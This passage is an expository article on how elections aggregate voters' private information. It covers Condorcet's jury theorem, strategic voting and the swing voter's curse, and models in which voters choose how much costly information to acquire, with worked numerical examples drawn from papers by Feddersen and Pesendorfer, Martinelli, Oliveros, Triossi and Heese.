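# Information aggregation in elections when voters choose how much to learn and politicians try to persuade them

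## The voting model and what counts as aggregating information

Information aggregation in elections is the pooling, through votes, of knowledge that no single voter has in full. Economists and political theorists study it with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people do. In the usual model, voters choose between two policies without knowing which would serve them better, and each has some imperfect private evidence. The question, which goes back to a 1785 essay by the Marquis de Condorcet, is whether the election result is the same as it would have been if everyone had known the truth. Researchers later studied what happens when voters must spend time or money to get evidence, or when a politician with a stake in the result decides what evidence they see. Both lines of research build on a simpler model, in which evidence is free and nobody tampers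 with it.

### The common model

*Persuasion and Information Aggregation in Elections* (Heese and Lauermann, 2019) gives a compact form of the model that most of this literature shares. There are 2n+1 voters, two policies, A and B, and two possible states of the world, α and β. Voters do not observe the state, but they share a prior, which is the probability they assign to α before seeing any evidence. The policy with more votes wins.

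Voters differ in their threshold of doubt, a number y between 0 and 1. A voter prefers A when she thinks the probability of α exceeds her y. She has such a threshold if, for example, A is worth 1−y to her in state α and −y in state β, while B is worth nothing in either. If she gives α probability p, her expected gain from A is p(1−y) − (1−p)y = p−y. A voter with a threshold of 0.3 backs A on fairly weak evidence, and one with a threshold of 0.8 needs strong evidence. Voters with thresholds of exactly 0 or 1 are partisans, who prefer the same policy whatever the state. Each voter knows her own threshold and how thresholds are distributed in the population, but not any other voter's threshold.

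Each voter also receives a signal, a piece of private but inconclusive evidence about the state. In the simplest version, the signal points to α or β and is right with probability 1/2 + x, where x is its precision. Given the state, voters' signals are independent of one another.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet's case has no partisans. Everyone wants A in α and B in β, and each person votes for whichever policy her own evidence favours. Gradwohl, Heller and Hillman (2022), in *Social Media and Democracy*, illustrate it with voters who are right 55 percent of the time, a precision of 0.05. Eleven such voters, deciding by majority, are right about 63 percent of the time. Among 101 voters, the expected number of correct votes is 55.55, with a standard deviation of almost exactly 5, and a correct decision needs 51. The group therefore errs only when the count falls at least about one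 standard deviation below its average, so the majority is right about 84 percent of the time. With 1,001 voters, it is right about 99.9 percent of the time.

Under the jury theorem, if voters decide independently and each is right with the same probability above one half, the probability of a correct majority approaches one as the group grows. This follows from the law of large numbers, which also applies to rules other than simple majority. *Elections, information aggregation, and strategic voting* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1999) gives the condition for a jury. If each juror independently votes to convict a guilty defendant with probability PG and an innocent one with probability PI, a large jury almost always reaches the right verdict when the share of votes required for conviction lies between PI and PG. If PG is 0.6 and PI is 0.3, for example, a simple majority rule works well in a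 large jury, but a two-thirds rule acquits nearly every guilty defendant, and adding jurors makes these wrongful acquittals more likely.

### The full-information outcome

When voters have different thresholds, no policy is correct for all of them. Researchers therefore compare election results with the full-information outcome, the policy the majority would elect if everyone knew the state. In the model above, everyone except the B-partisans prefers A when they know the state is α, and only the A-partisans prefer A when they know it is β. If neither group of partisans makes up half the electorate, the full-information outcome is A in α and B in β. An election aggregates information if the probability of the full-information outcome approaches one in each state as the electorate grows.

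The words "in each of the two states" rule out cases where the electorate is usually right but its votes don't reflect voters' signals. Suppose voters begin 90 percent sure that the state is α, and their signals are right 55 percent of the time. A voter whose signal points to β still thinks α is about 88 percent likely. If everyone's threshold for choosing A is one half, everyone votes for A whatever their signal, and the electorate is right 90 percent of the time. But the wrong policy always wins in state β, however many voters there are.

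The full-information outcome does not always maximize total welfare. *Voter Attention and Distributive Politics* (Heese, 2020) gives the example of a reform that slightly benefits 51 percent of citizens and badly hurts the other 49 percent. The reform is the full-information outcome because a majority would vote for it if fully informed. But if each winner gains 1 and each loser loses 100, total welfare is much higher under the status quo. Because each person has one vote regardless of how much they stand to gain or lose, an election can aggregate information perfectly and still choose the policy that does more harm.

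### Voting on one's own evidence, and voting as if it mattered

Condorcet's voters vote sincerely, meaning that each chooses the policy she would pick if the decision were hers alone, given the prior and her own signal. A strategic voter recognizes that her ballot changes the result only when the other votes are exactly tied, which makes her pivotal. So she considers what would probably be true of the world if the others had tied, and votes for the policy that would be better in that case, even if she thinks a tie is unlikely.

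Suppose three jurors must be unanimous to convict. Guilt and innocence are equally likely at the outset, and each juror has an independent signal that is right 70 percent of the time. A juror whose signal points to innocence would, on that evidence alone, put the chance of guilt at 0.3. But her vote matters only if the other two have voted to convict. If they voted according to their signals, two signals point to guilt and one to innocence. The probability of that combination is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.147 if the defendant is guilty and 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.063 if the defendant is innocent, so the chance of guilt is 0.147 / 0.210 = 0.7. If she would convict at any probability above one half, she should vote to convict despite her own signal.

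All three jurors can reason this way, so sincere voting cannot be an equilibrium, where each person's behaviour is best given everyone else's. In the symmetric equilibrium, a juror with a guilty signal always votes to convict, and one with an innocent signal does so about 31 percent of the time. The jury then convicts an innocent defendant 14 percent of the time and a guilty one 50 percent of the time, compared with 2.7 and 34 percent if everyone voted sincerely. Majority rule does better overall than unanimity with either kind of voting. Under majority rule, a juror's vote matters only when the other two split, which means their signals cancel, so each juror can vote on their own signal. The verdict is right 78 percent of the time, whether the defendant is guilty or innocent.

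The 1999 essay considers a jury of twelve in which each juror's signal is correct 80 percent of the time and each juror wants to be 90 percent sure of guilt before convicting. For this jury, requiring unanimity produces more wrongful convictions and more wrongful acquittals than requiring seven votes. Under unanimity, the chance of convicting an innocent defendant does not shrink to zero even in very large juries. Letting jurors talk before voting can remove much of unanimity's disadvantage. If their standards of doubt are similar enough, they can pool their signals, and the voting rule then hardly matters.

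The problem also arises under rules other than unanimity. Austen-Smith and Banks (1996), in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, showed that sincere voting by everyone is generally not an equilibrium, even when all voters want the same thing. Under majority rule, lopsided evidence is enough to cause the problem. Suppose three voters start from even odds, and their signals point to α 90 percent of the time in state α and 40 percent of the time in state β. A voter with an α signal thinks α is about 69 percent likely and sincerely votes for A. But if the other two vote sincerely and split, one of them has a β signal, which is rare in state α. Taking that into account, she should put α at about 46 percent and vote for B.

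This result undermined the usual proof of Condorcet's theorem but did not show the theorem false. When voters share a common interest, the strategy that is best for the group is an equilibrium, because any departure from it that made one voter better off would make everyone better off. So wherever sincere voting leads a large group to the right answer, some equilibrium does at least as well. *Sincere voting in large elections* (Acharya and Meirowitz, 2017) also showed that sincere voting can be an equilibrium in large electorates, reversing the Austen-Smith and Banks finding, once the model includes voters who receive no information in favour of either side.

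Some modellers prefer to assume that people vote sincerely. Gradwohl and colleagues do so, arguing that strategic voting requires people to believe that their vote could decide the election. Assuming sincere voting has a drawback when the model includes partisans.

### The strategic theorem, and why voters offset partisans

Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1997), in *Voting Behavior and Information Aggregation in Elections With Private Information*, proved that strategic voters with differing preferences elect the candidate who would have won if all private information had been common knowledge. In Heese and Lauermann's restatement for the two-state model, the probability that A wins in α and B wins in β approaches one as the electorate grows, in every sequence of equilibria. Equilibria here are symmetric across voters, and partisans vote for their own side. The theorem holds for any prior strictly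 between 0 and 1 and any informative signals, however weak, whereas Condorcet's classical version requires signals strong enough to overcome the prior.

For example, suppose 30 percent of voters are A-partisans, 10 percent are B-partisans, and the remaining 60 percent have thresholds spread evenly between 0 and 1. Signals are right 60 percent of the time and the prior is even. Under full information, A would get 90 percent of the vote in α and 30 percent in β. If everyone votes sincerely, A gets 61.2 percent in α and 58.8 percent in β. A wins in both states because its partisan advantage outweighs the evidence, and a larger electorate makes the wrong result in β more certain.

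A vote changes the outcome only if the other votes are tied. A tie is improbable in either state, but in a large electorate it is far more probable in β, where the race is closer. A voter who supposes that her vote is decisive must therefore think β likely, so some of those who would have voted for A switch to B, and A's share falls in both states. If it fell so far that the race became closer in α than in β, a tie would be evidence for α and voters would switch back. The switching stops when the race is about equally close in both states. In this example, that happens when voters who suppose a tie give α a probability of about 0.33 before consulting their signals. A then wins 51.1 percent of the vote in α and 48.9 percent in β.

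The adjustment cancels the partisans' advantage, so the remaining difference between the states comes from the signals. The margin of victory, the distance between a policy's expected vote share and one half, is only about one percentage point. But by the law of large numbers, any fixed margin makes the favored policy almost certain to win in a large enough electorate. With 10,001 voters, the full-information outcome occurs about 98 percent of the time. Only the votes of people with thresholds between roughly 0.24 and 0.42, about a tenth of the electorate, depend on what they have learned.

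Feddersen and Pesendorfer's original model has a continuum of states, such as degrees of quality. As the electorate grows, the fraction of voters who use their private information shrinks to zero, because a tie in a large electorate identifies the state almost exactly, and a private signal then adds little for anyone who isn't nearly indifferent. The number of voters who use their information still grows fast enough to determine the result. Their theorem also implies that elections should be close under any voting rule. If a candidate needs 60 percent of the vote to win, she gets very close to 60 percent.

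This is demanding for voters, who must know roughly how many partisans are on each side and respond in the right proportion, though none of them has to know the state.

### The swing voter's curse

Where people may abstain, the same reasoning can lead them to do so even when voting costs nothing. In *The Swing Voter's Curse*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1995) consider a vote between a status quo and an alternative whose cost may be high or low. Everyone wants the status quo if the cost is high and the alternative if it is low. At least one voter knows the cost, and the uninformed voters think it is 90 percent likely to be high. If all the uninformed vote for the status quo, an uninformed voter can be decisive only when somebody has voted for the alternative, which happens only when the cost is low, so her vote would be a mistake whenever it counted. If they all vote for the alternative instead,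 each would rather switch back. If they all abstain, a single uninformed vote can affect the result only by cancelling the vote of a lone informed citizen. Abstaining is therefore strictly better for her than voting for either side, although she is 90 percent sure which side is right. The name echoes the winner's curse in auctions, where winning is evidence that one has bid too much.

When the electorate includes partisans, some uninformed independents vote instead of abstaining. In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's illustration, 36 percent of the electorate always support one candidate, 28 percent always support the other, and 36 percent are independents, a tenth of whom know the state. The uninformed independents therefore make up 32.4 percent of the electorate. In a large election, about 8 percent of the electorate are uninformed independents who vote for the candidate with fewer partisans,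 which offsets the other candidate's partisan advantage. The remaining uninformed independents, about 24 percent of the electorate, abstain. The informed 3.6 percent then decide the outcome, and the winner leads by about 5 percent of the votes cast. The prior does not enter this calculation, so the uninformed independents who vote may all be voting for the candidate they think is probably worse.

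### Where free information still fails

In the theorem, every persuadable voter moves towards A when news favours α. Bhattacharya (2013), in *Preference Monotonicity and Information Aggregation in Elections*, asked what happens when the same news pushes some voters towards a policy and others away from it. His condition is that, for any given change in beliefs about the state, a randomly drawn voter must be strictly more likely to switch towards one alternative than away from it. If the condition holds, large elections aggregate information under any voting rule. If it fails, then for large classes of voting rules there are equilibria that very probably fail to produce the full-information outcome.

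An earlier version, *Preference Monotonicity and Information Aggregation in Elections* (Bhattacharya 2007), gives the example of an isolated country voting on free trade. Nobody knows whether its comparative advantage lies in industry or farming. Evidence for industry makes industrial workers more supportive of free trade and farmers more opposed. In this setting, the failure to aggregate information does not depend on the accuracy of the signals or the sizes of the opposed groups.

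*Condorcet Jury Theorem in a Spatial Model of Elections* (Bhattacharya, 2021) shows most clearly how the failure arises. An incumbent in the centre faces a challenger who may be on the left or on the right. Left-leaning voters want the challenger only if she is on the left, right-leaning voters want her only if she is on the right, and those in between always want the incumbent. Suppose right-leaning voters are a majority, so the full-information outcome is the challenger when she is on the right and the incumbent otherwise. A large election then has three equilibria. In the first, the median voter responds to her signal and the full-information outcome wins. In the second, a tie would leave voters unsure where the challenger stands, so the milder members of both groups vote for the incumbent. Only the two extremes support the challenger, and they are too few to elect her whichever side she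 is on. In the third, a tie would convince voters that the challenger is on the left, so nearly all left-leaning voters support her and the right-leaning majority keeps the incumbent, again whichever side she is on.

Each pattern sustains itself, so the failure is one of coordination. A good equilibrium exists, but nothing in the model leads voters to it. Under some supermajority or submajority rules, no good equilibrium exists. Bhattacharya links the pull towards the incumbent to referendums, where the status quo often survives. By his count, Australian voters had passed only 8 of 44 proposed constitutional changes, and American voters passed 41 percent of statewide initiatives between 1904 and 2019. These figures fit the theory but support it only weakly, since the proposals could also have failed because most people disliked them.

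Aggregation can also fail when voters have no conflict of interest. Barelli, Bhattacharya and Siga (2022), in *Full Information Equivalence in Large Elections*, characterised when aggregation is feasible for two or more alternatives and a broad family of scoring rules. For example, suppose there are three states, in which 30, 50 and 70 percent of voters receive signal a, and everyone agrees that A is best in the first and third states and B in the second. If all voters use the same strategy, A's expected vote share is linear in the share of a signals, so if it is above half at 30 and 70 percent, it is also above half at 50 percent. No common strategy can therefore get all three states right, even though the signals taken together would reveal the state.

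When the size of the electorate is uncertain, the jury theorem also depends on turnout. Ekmekci and Lauermann (2021), in *Information Aggregation in Poisson-Elections*, find that it holds in every equilibrium only if expected turnout is the same in both states. Exact ties are more common in small electorates, so if fewer people vote in one state, a voter who supposes a tie has reason to think that state more likely, independently of anyone's evidence.

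Elections also generally fail to reproduce the full-information outcome when the distribution of preferences is uncertain, as Feddersen and Pesendorfer showed in 1997. In the worked example with 30 and 10 percent partisans, voters could offset A's advantage because they knew how large it was. When they don't know, a close race may mean that the state is β or only that there are fewer A-partisans than expected, and voters cannot tell which.

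Mandler (2012), in *The fragility of information aggregation in large elections*, studies uncertainty about signals rather than preferences. Everyone in the model wants the better candidate, but voters are slightly unsure how often signals point to the right one. A voter who supposes a tie must consider which signal frequencies would have split the vote evenly. Those frequencies may be very improbable beforehand, but once she supposes a tie, they are nearly the only ones left to consider. She therefore votes for whichever candidate is better at those frequencies, even if the other is better at the more likely ones. Mandler found that the candidate less likely to be correct, given everyone's signals, can win with probability near one, even when the uncertainty is arbitrarily small. The theorem thus depends on voters being certain of the quality of one another's evidence, and a politician who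 sends private messages can try to destroy that certainty.

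## Costly information and rational ignorance

So far, voters have received their signals without effort. Real voters must spend time reading, listening and thinking, and one vote rarely changes the result, so they have little reason to become informed. Staying uninformed for this reason is known as rational ignorance. The American economist Anthony Downs made the argument in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957). A voter benefits from a well-informed electorate whether or not he is informed himself, and he cannot produce those benefits alone if everyone else is badly informed. So, Downs wrote, "he refuses to get enough information to discover his true views". Because everyone has the same incentive, Downs concluded that elections do not reflect what citizens truly want.

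*Would Rational Voters Acquire Costly Information?* (Martinelli 2003) shows that even if each voter in a large electorate learns very little, the election can do better than a coin toss, because a large electorate can pool many small pieces of evidence. Martinelli's model shows when this pooling succeeds.

### How much one voter learns

There are 2n+1 voters and two equally likely states. Each voter is an A-partisan with probability ε and a B-partisan with the same probability. The others, whom Martinelli calls moderates, want A in state α and B in state β, and each gains r if the right policy wins instead of the wrong one. A moderate chooses the precision x of her signal, from 0 (a coin toss) to 1/2 (certainty), at cost C(x). This cost is zero at x = 0 and rises at an increasing rate.

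Her signal only matters if her vote does. Let p be the probability that the other votes are exactly tied. If she votes as her signal suggests, she is right with probability 1/2 + x, so the vote is worth p × (1/2 + x) × r to her. Each extra unit of precision adds p × r to this and costs C′(x), the marginal cost. She therefore learns up to the point where

p × r = C′(x).

The chance of a tie depends on how much the others learn. If the other moderates also choose precision x, then any given voter backs the right policy with probability 1/2 + (1−2ε)x, and

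p = (2n choose n) × (1/4 − (1−2ε)²x²)ⁿ.

In equilibrium the same x satisfies both equations. When no voter has any information, p is about 0.08 with 101 voters, 0.025 with 1,001 and 0.0008 with a million, shrinking roughly in proportion to 1/√n. Ties are even rarer when the other voters are informed, because their votes lean towards the right policy. So each voter's precision falls to zero as the electorate grows, consistent with the weak claim.

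### The race between numbers and precision

If there are no partisans, the expected number of correct votes among N voters of precision x exceeds N/2 by Nx. The standard deviation of the number of correct votes is about √N/2. The probability that the majority is right therefore depends on the ratio of the two, 2x√N.

If x stayed fixed, this ratio would grow without limit and the majority would become certain to be right, as in Condorcet's theorem. If x falls in proportion to 1/√N, the ratio stays the same, and so does the majority's chance of being right. Quadrupling the electorate then makes up for halving everyone's precision. If x falls faster than that, the ratio shrinks toward zero and the majority's chance of being right approaches one half. This is why Martinelli's proof works with the product of x and √n.

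How fast a voter's precision x falls as a tie becomes less likely depends on the cost of the first small steps in learning. If the cost is x², the marginal cost is 2x, so halving the chance of a tie roughly halves the precision a voter acquires. If the cost is x³, the marginal cost is 3x², which is nearly flat near zero, and halving the chance of a tie cuts precision by only about 30 percent. If the cost is x to the power 1.5, the marginal cost rises steeply from the start, and halving the chance of a tie cuts precision by three quarters.

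Martinelli's theorem establishes this for any cost function of this kind. C′(0) is the marginal cost of information for a voter who has none, and C″(0) is the rate at which marginal cost starts to rise.

- If C′(0) and C″(0) are both zero, the probability of the right choice approaches one as the electorate grows.
- If C′(0) is zero and C″(0) is a positive finite number c, the probability approaches Φ(k), where k solves k/φ(k) = 4(r/c)(1−2ε). Here φ is the density of the standard normal distribution, and Φ is its cumulative probability.
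- If C′(0) is above zero, or C″(0) is infinite, the probability approaches one half.

The table shows how this works for two cost functions when the stake r is 1 and there are no partisans.

| Voters | Cost x²: one voter is right | Cost x²: the majority is right | Cost x³: one voter is right | Cost x³: the majority is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 53.2% | 74.2% | 58.2% | 95.3% |
| 1,001 | 51.0% | 74.2% | 53.2% | 98.0% |
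| About a million | 50.03% | 74.1% | 50.15% | 99.9% |
| Limit | 50% | 74.1% | 50% | 100% |

With the cubic cost, the majority's error rate falls from 4.7 percent with 101 voters to 2.0 percent with 1,001, even though each voter knows less. With the quadratic cost, the error rate stays near 26 percent whatever the size of the electorate. With a cost of x to the power 1.5, a majority of 1,001 voters is already right only 50.7 percent of the time, hardly better than a coin toss.

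In the quadratic case, the majority's accuracy settles at 74 percent. If voters learned enough to push it higher, ties would become rarer, and each voter would want to learn less. Raising the stakes, r, from 1 to 10 raises the limit from 74 to 96 percent, and at r = 100 it is above 99 percent. Partisans lower the limit, to about 65 percent if they make up half the electorate.

These results describe the equilibrium in which voters learn. When there are no partisans, it is also an equilibrium for everyone to vote for the same policy without learning anything, because no single vote can change the outcome. The theorem in Martinelli (2006), the published version of the paper, shows that successful equilibria exist but does not rule out others.

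### Too little learning

Even when the election partly succeeds, voters would be better off if they all learned more. Information is a public good, since one voter's careful reading helps everyone who shares her interests, but she bears its whole cost, so no voter has reason to learn more on her own. With 1,001 voters and the quadratic cost, each voter chooses a precision of about 0.010. If everyone doubled it, the majority would be right 90 percent of the time instead of 74. Each voter's cost would rise by about 0.0003, in units where the stake is 1, and she would gain 0.16.

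A single person deciding for everyone would do better in this example. Her vote always counts, so she would pay 0.25 for complete certainty. The large electorate is right only 74 percent of the time, although it spends almost nothing per head. After subtracting the cost of information, a voter's payoff is nearly the same in both cases, 0.75 with the single decider and 0.74 with the large electorate. With the cubic cost, the large electorate does clearly better than the single decider, because it is almost always right and each voter again spends almost nothing.

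In textbook models of public goods, people stop contributing once others have given enough that giving more isn't worthwhile, so total contributions level off. Here the first bit of information takes almost no effort to acquire and there is always some chance of a tie, so every moderate contributes something. As the electorate grows, the total precision of voters' information increases without limit, even though each voter's share shrinks toward zero.

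### Why the result is always close

Martinelli also proved that if C′(0) is zero, the winner's lead as a share of the vote shrinks to zero as the electorate grows. Each voter is barely more likely to be right than wrong, so votes split almost evenly. The close race also gives voters a reason to learn. If one policy were expected to win comfortably, a tie would be so unlikely that nobody would gather information, and the lead would disappear.

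In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model, elections are close because few voters let their evidence decide their vote. In the costly-information model, every moderate votes according to their evidence, but elections are still close because that evidence is weak.

With a million voters and the cubic cost, the right policy's expected vote share is 50.15 percent, a lead of about 3,100 votes. Chance typically moves the lead by about 1,000 votes, so the right policy wins about 99.9 percent of the time if voters' errors are independent. But if a misleading news story unexpectedly turned three voters in a thousand from the right policy to the wrong one, the right policy's expected share would fall to 49.85 percent, and it would nearly always lose. Martinelli assumes that voters each gather their own evidence, and notes that the analysis would change if they talked to each other or relied on the same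 sources.

### Is a little information almost free?

The strong claim fails only if the first bit of information costs next to nothing. Martinelli thinks this assumption is reasonable, because people come across political news in everyday life and using it may take only a little attention. Downs had also considered information that reaches voters free, but thought they would be unwilling to absorb even that. If some useful information costs nothing, including the effort of absorbing it, each voter's precision never falls below a fixed level, and Condorcet's result holds again.

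If even the first bit of information costs something, however little, voters learn nothing once the electorate is large enough. Suppose the right policy is worth $1,000 to a voter, and each percentage point of precision costs her at least one cent. With more than about 640,000 voters, the chance of a tie is below one in a thousand even if nobody knows anything. A percentage point of precision is then worth less than a cent, so no one learns, and the right policy wins only half the time.

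The amounts at stake are tiny even when the condition holds. With a million voters, the cubic cost and the same $1,000 stake, the information a voter chooses to acquire is worth about a thousandth of a cent to her. It is hard to believe that anyone adjusts her reading habits for so little. Martinelli acknowledges that voters who treated their chance of being decisive as exactly zero would learn nothing, with serious consequences for the result. But others may overestimate how much their vote counts, or enjoy believing that it counts, and they would learn more than the model predicts. The theorem shows that self-interested voters could in principle choose well, but their habits of attention may matter more than their calculations.

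A small amount of information is also useful only if it can change a vote. Suppose a voter thinks there is a 60 percent chance that A is better and considers either mistake equally bad. A signal that is right 51 percent of the time is worthless to her, because she will vote for A either way. *Does Free Information Provision Crowd Out Costly Information Acquisition?* makes the general point that an arbitrarily small amount of information can change a decision only if the person is exactly indifferent, which is rare in real life.

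Martinelli's moderates are indifferent before they learn, because the two states are equally likely and both mistakes are equally bad. But the model doesn't depend entirely on this symmetry. Suppose 30 percent of voters are A-partisans, 10 percent are B-partisans and the rest are moderates. In a large electorate, about a third of the moderates then vote for B without learning anything, which offsets A's advantage. The other two thirds learn a little and follow their signals. In equilibrium, moderates do equally well with either strategy, so a little information is still worth acquiring. With the quadratic cost, the imbalance reduces the majority's accuracy in the limit to about 62 percent, compared with 67 percent if the same number of partisans were evenly split.

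This adjustment works because all the moderates have the same preferences. If some were more afraid of wrongly choosing A and others of wrongly choosing B, they could not all be indifferent at once.

### Voters with different preferences

In the model of *Aggregation of endogenous information in large elections* (Oliveros 2013), everyone must vote. Each voter suffers one loss if A wins when B is better and another if B wins when A is better. The ratio of the two losses determines which way she leans, or her threshold of doubt, and their sum measures how much she cares about the election.

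Voters whose two losses are similar learn something and vote as their signal suggests. The others learn nothing and vote for the side they lean towards, because any signal they would be willing to acquire would be too weak to change their minds. Among those who learn, precision satisfies C′(x) = p(θ_a + θ_q)/2, where θ_a and θ_q are the two losses and p is again the chance that a vote is decisive, so voters who care more learn more. Knowledge therefore varies among voters, as it does in real electorates, whereas Martinelli's moderates all know the same amount.

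Differences in voters' leanings make it harder for large elections to reach the right choice. As the electorate grows, those who learn acquire weaker signals, and weaker signals can sway only voters who are closer to indifference, so fewer people learn. The average precision across the whole electorate is roughly the share who learn times the precision x of their signals, so it falls like x². For the election to succeed, the cost of acquiring a little information therefore has to be lower than in Martinelli's basic model. Oliveros proved this for electorates where the two states are equally likely and the two losses are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If C″(0) is above zero, as with a quadratic cost, the probability of the right choice approaches one half. If C″(0) is zero but C‴(0) is not, as with a cubic cost, the probability stays above one half but need not approach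 one. If C‴(0) is zero too, as with a cost of x⁴, the probability approaches one.

For example, suppose voters' thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with the payoffs of the common model. With the quadratic cost, only about six of 1,001 voters learn anything, and the majority is right 50.1 percent of the time. With the cubic cost, the majority in a large electorate is right about 63 percent of the time. It would be certain to be right if all voters wanted the same thing.

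Differences in how much people care do not make the conditions stricter. According to Oliveros, Martinelli had found that full success requires C′(0), C″(0) and C‴(0) to be zero when voters differ only in their leanings. An electorate in which some people know much more than others can therefore do as well under the same conditions as one in which everyone who learns knows the same amount.

### Voters with different skills

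Triossi's *Costly information acquisition. Better to toss a coin?* (2009), a draft of an article published in 2013, returns to voters who all want the same thing but differ in how easily they learn about politics. A voter's type α runs from 0 for the most skilled to 1 for the least, and higher types face a higher cost for the same precision. For the most skilled voter, the marginal cost of information starts at zero, as in the cases where information aggregation succeeds in Martinelli's model.

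As the electorate grows and ties become rarer, each informed voter learns less, and a smaller share of voters is skilled enough to find learning worthwhile. Suppose skill is spread evenly, the stake is 1 and type α has marginal cost 2x + 2α, so that the most skilled voter has the quadratic cost x². With 1,001 voters, only about 13 learn anything, with an average precision of about 0.006, and together they give the right policy an expected edge of 0.08 votes. With a million voters, about 400 learn, but their average precision is only 0.0002, so their combined edge is still 0.08 votes. The uninformed voters split evenly on average, and the random variation in their votes grows with the size of the electorate, so the informed voters' edge soon has almost no effect on the result. The election is right 50.2 percent of the time with 1,001 voters, and the figure tends to one half as the electorate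 grows. If every voter were as skilled as the best, it would be 74 percent.

Triossi proved that the election becomes a coin toss if marginal cost rises at a positive initial rate with either precision or lack of skill. The majority can do better only if both initial rates are zero. For example, if a voter with lack of skill α has marginal cost (x+α)² at precision x, the majority is right about 74 percent of the time in the limit. If everyone in this example had the most skilled voter's cost, x³/3, the majority would almost certainly be right, by Martinelli's theorem. A marginal cost of (x+α)³ is low enough for the probability of a correct choice to approach one even though voters differ in skill.

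In the unfavourable cases, a large electorate can have an equilibrium with learning only if the probability of each state times the gain from choosing correctly in it is the same for both states. If the two products differ, no one learns and everyone votes for the policy that is correct in the state with the larger product. Almost all voters are uninformed, so a tie is a realistic possibility only if they divide between the two policies, and they divide only if they are indifferent. When the products differ, they are indifferent only if ties are noticeably more likely in one state than in the other, and an edge of a tenth of a vote is too small to create that difference.

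Triossi then asked whether it would help to let only skilled citizens vote, as Plato and John Stuart Mill suggested in different forms. In the model it does, because it removes the random votes of people who know nothing. With the costs in the example above, if 1,001 people vote and all belong to the most skilled 1.2 percent of a population of about 85,000, each has reason to learn something, and the majority is right about 65 percent of the time. If all 85,000 voted, the majority would be right about half the time. The cutoff has to become stricter as the number of voters grows. In this example, a million voters would have to come from the top few hundredths of one percent.

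Triossi prefers to read the same result as an argument for education, since it would also follow if the less skilled became more skilled. The argument for exclusion relies heavily on the assumption that all citizens want the same policy in each state, so that the excluded lose nothing by leaving the choice to others. If their interests differ from those of skilled voters, excluding them would change which majority the election serves. The argument also assumes that someone can identify the skilled. Triossi mentions the literacy tests that southern US states used until 1965, which officials applied in ways that kept Black citizens from voting.

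Exclusion might not be necessary if unskilled citizens could abstain. In Triossi's model they would want to, since they have no leaning to express and fewer random votes improve the result for everyone. Triossi suggests that abstention could replace exclusion but does not prove it for a model with voluntary voting.

### Voters who may abstain

Voters who lean towards one side have more reason to vote even if they know little. *Abstention, ideology and information acquisition* (Oliveros 2012) allows for this. Its voters differ in their leaning and in the intensity of their preferences, and they choose both how much to learn and whether to vote. Voting costs nothing in the model.

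Voters who lean strongly to one side learn nothing and vote for it. Those with a milder leaning learn a little, vote for their side if the signal supports it, and abstain if it does not. Voters with no strong leaning learn nothing and abstain if they care little, but those who care a lot may learn the most and vote for whichever policy their signal supports. Abstaining can be better than voting for either side because of the swing voter's curse.

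Among people who care little about the result, learning is therefore zero at both extremes and in the centre, and positive among mild supporters of either side. People in the centre have the most open minds, but information strong enough to be useful to them would cost more than it is worth to them. Larcinese, in *Information Acquisition, Ideology and Turnout*, similarly concluded, from a model tested on data from the 1997 British Election Study, that the incentive to learn is highest at intermediate levels of partisanship. Voters who are indifferent between the parties see little value in voting, and strongly ideological voters expect that news will hardly change their minds.

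Better-informed people may also be less likely to vote. Suppose A is the better policy. People who lean mildly towards B stay at home more often as their signals become more precise, because those signals more often favour A. Among people who lean mildly towards A, more precise signals raise turnout. Studies usually find that informed people vote more, but Oliveros argues that these studies could not have detected this pattern because they compare informed and uninformed people without separating them by leaning.

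As the electorate grows, the precision of each nonpartisan's information falls towards zero, and so does the probability that she abstains. An uninformed voter abstains to leave the decision to people who know more. When nobody knows much, she gains little by doing so, and even a slight leaning is enough reason to vote. In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model, by contrast, abstention persists in large elections because a fixed share of voters know the state without having to acquire information.

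## Why voters' efforts to learn can reinforce each other

In the main version of Martinelli's model, where the prior is even, a voter has less reason to learn when the others learn more, because ties become rarer. Economists call such efforts strategic substitutes. Efforts are strategic complements when more effort by others leads each person to make more. Learning is a complement in games where people gain by matching one another's actions, as *Impacts of Public Information on Flexible Information Acquisition* (2022) notes. Voters gain nothing by matching each other, but Heese's *On Political Information and Culture* shows that their learning can also be a complement when the prior favours one policy.

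### How other people's learning can make a race closer

Suppose everyone wants A in state α and B in state β, both mistakes cost the same, and α is 75 percent likely. Without evidence, every voter prefers A. Let a share δ of the electorate vote for A without learning anything, while the rest acquire signals of precision x and follow them. A's expected vote share is then

δ + (1−δ)(1/2 + x) in state α, and δ + (1−δ)(1/2 − x) in state β.

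In α, informed and uninformed voters both push A's vote share above one half. In β, the uninformed give A a lead and the informed reduce it. If the informed know little, A is still ahead in β. As they learn more, its lead shrinks towards a tie, and a single ballot becomes more likely to decide the result.

Heese plots this effect for 401 voters, a fifth of whom vote for A without learning. If the other voters' signals are worthless, A's expected vote share is 60 percent in both states, a tie is very unlikely, and an extra unit of precision is worth about 0.00001 to a voter whose stake is 1. If their signals are right 62.5 percent of the time, A's expected share is 70 percent in α and exactly 50 percent in β. A tie in β is then much more likely, and the extra unit is worth about 0.01, nearly 900 times as much. If the others learn still more, B's expected share in β rises above half, ties become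 rare again, and the value falls.

When δ is very small, so that very few people vote for A without learning, one voter's learning substitutes for others' at every precision. When δ is larger but still below one half, the value of learning dips slightly as the others become informed, then rises, then falls. When δ is above one half, A's expected share in β stays above one half however much the others learn, so the final fall does not occur.

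### Two conditions and two equilibria

In a large electorate, every equilibrium in which anyone learns has this form: some voters learn and follow their signals, and the others vote for A. Nobody votes for B without evidence. Two conditions determine x and δ. Let Tα and Tβ be the probabilities of a tie in each state, and let wα and wβ be the probability of each state times the gain from choosing correctly in it. The first condition is that learners stop where the next bit of precision costs what it is worth:

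Tα·wα + Tβ·wβ = C′(x).

The second is that learning and voting for A without learning pay equally well, since some voters do each:

(Tα·wα + Tβ·wβ)(1/2 + x) − C(x) = Tα·wα.

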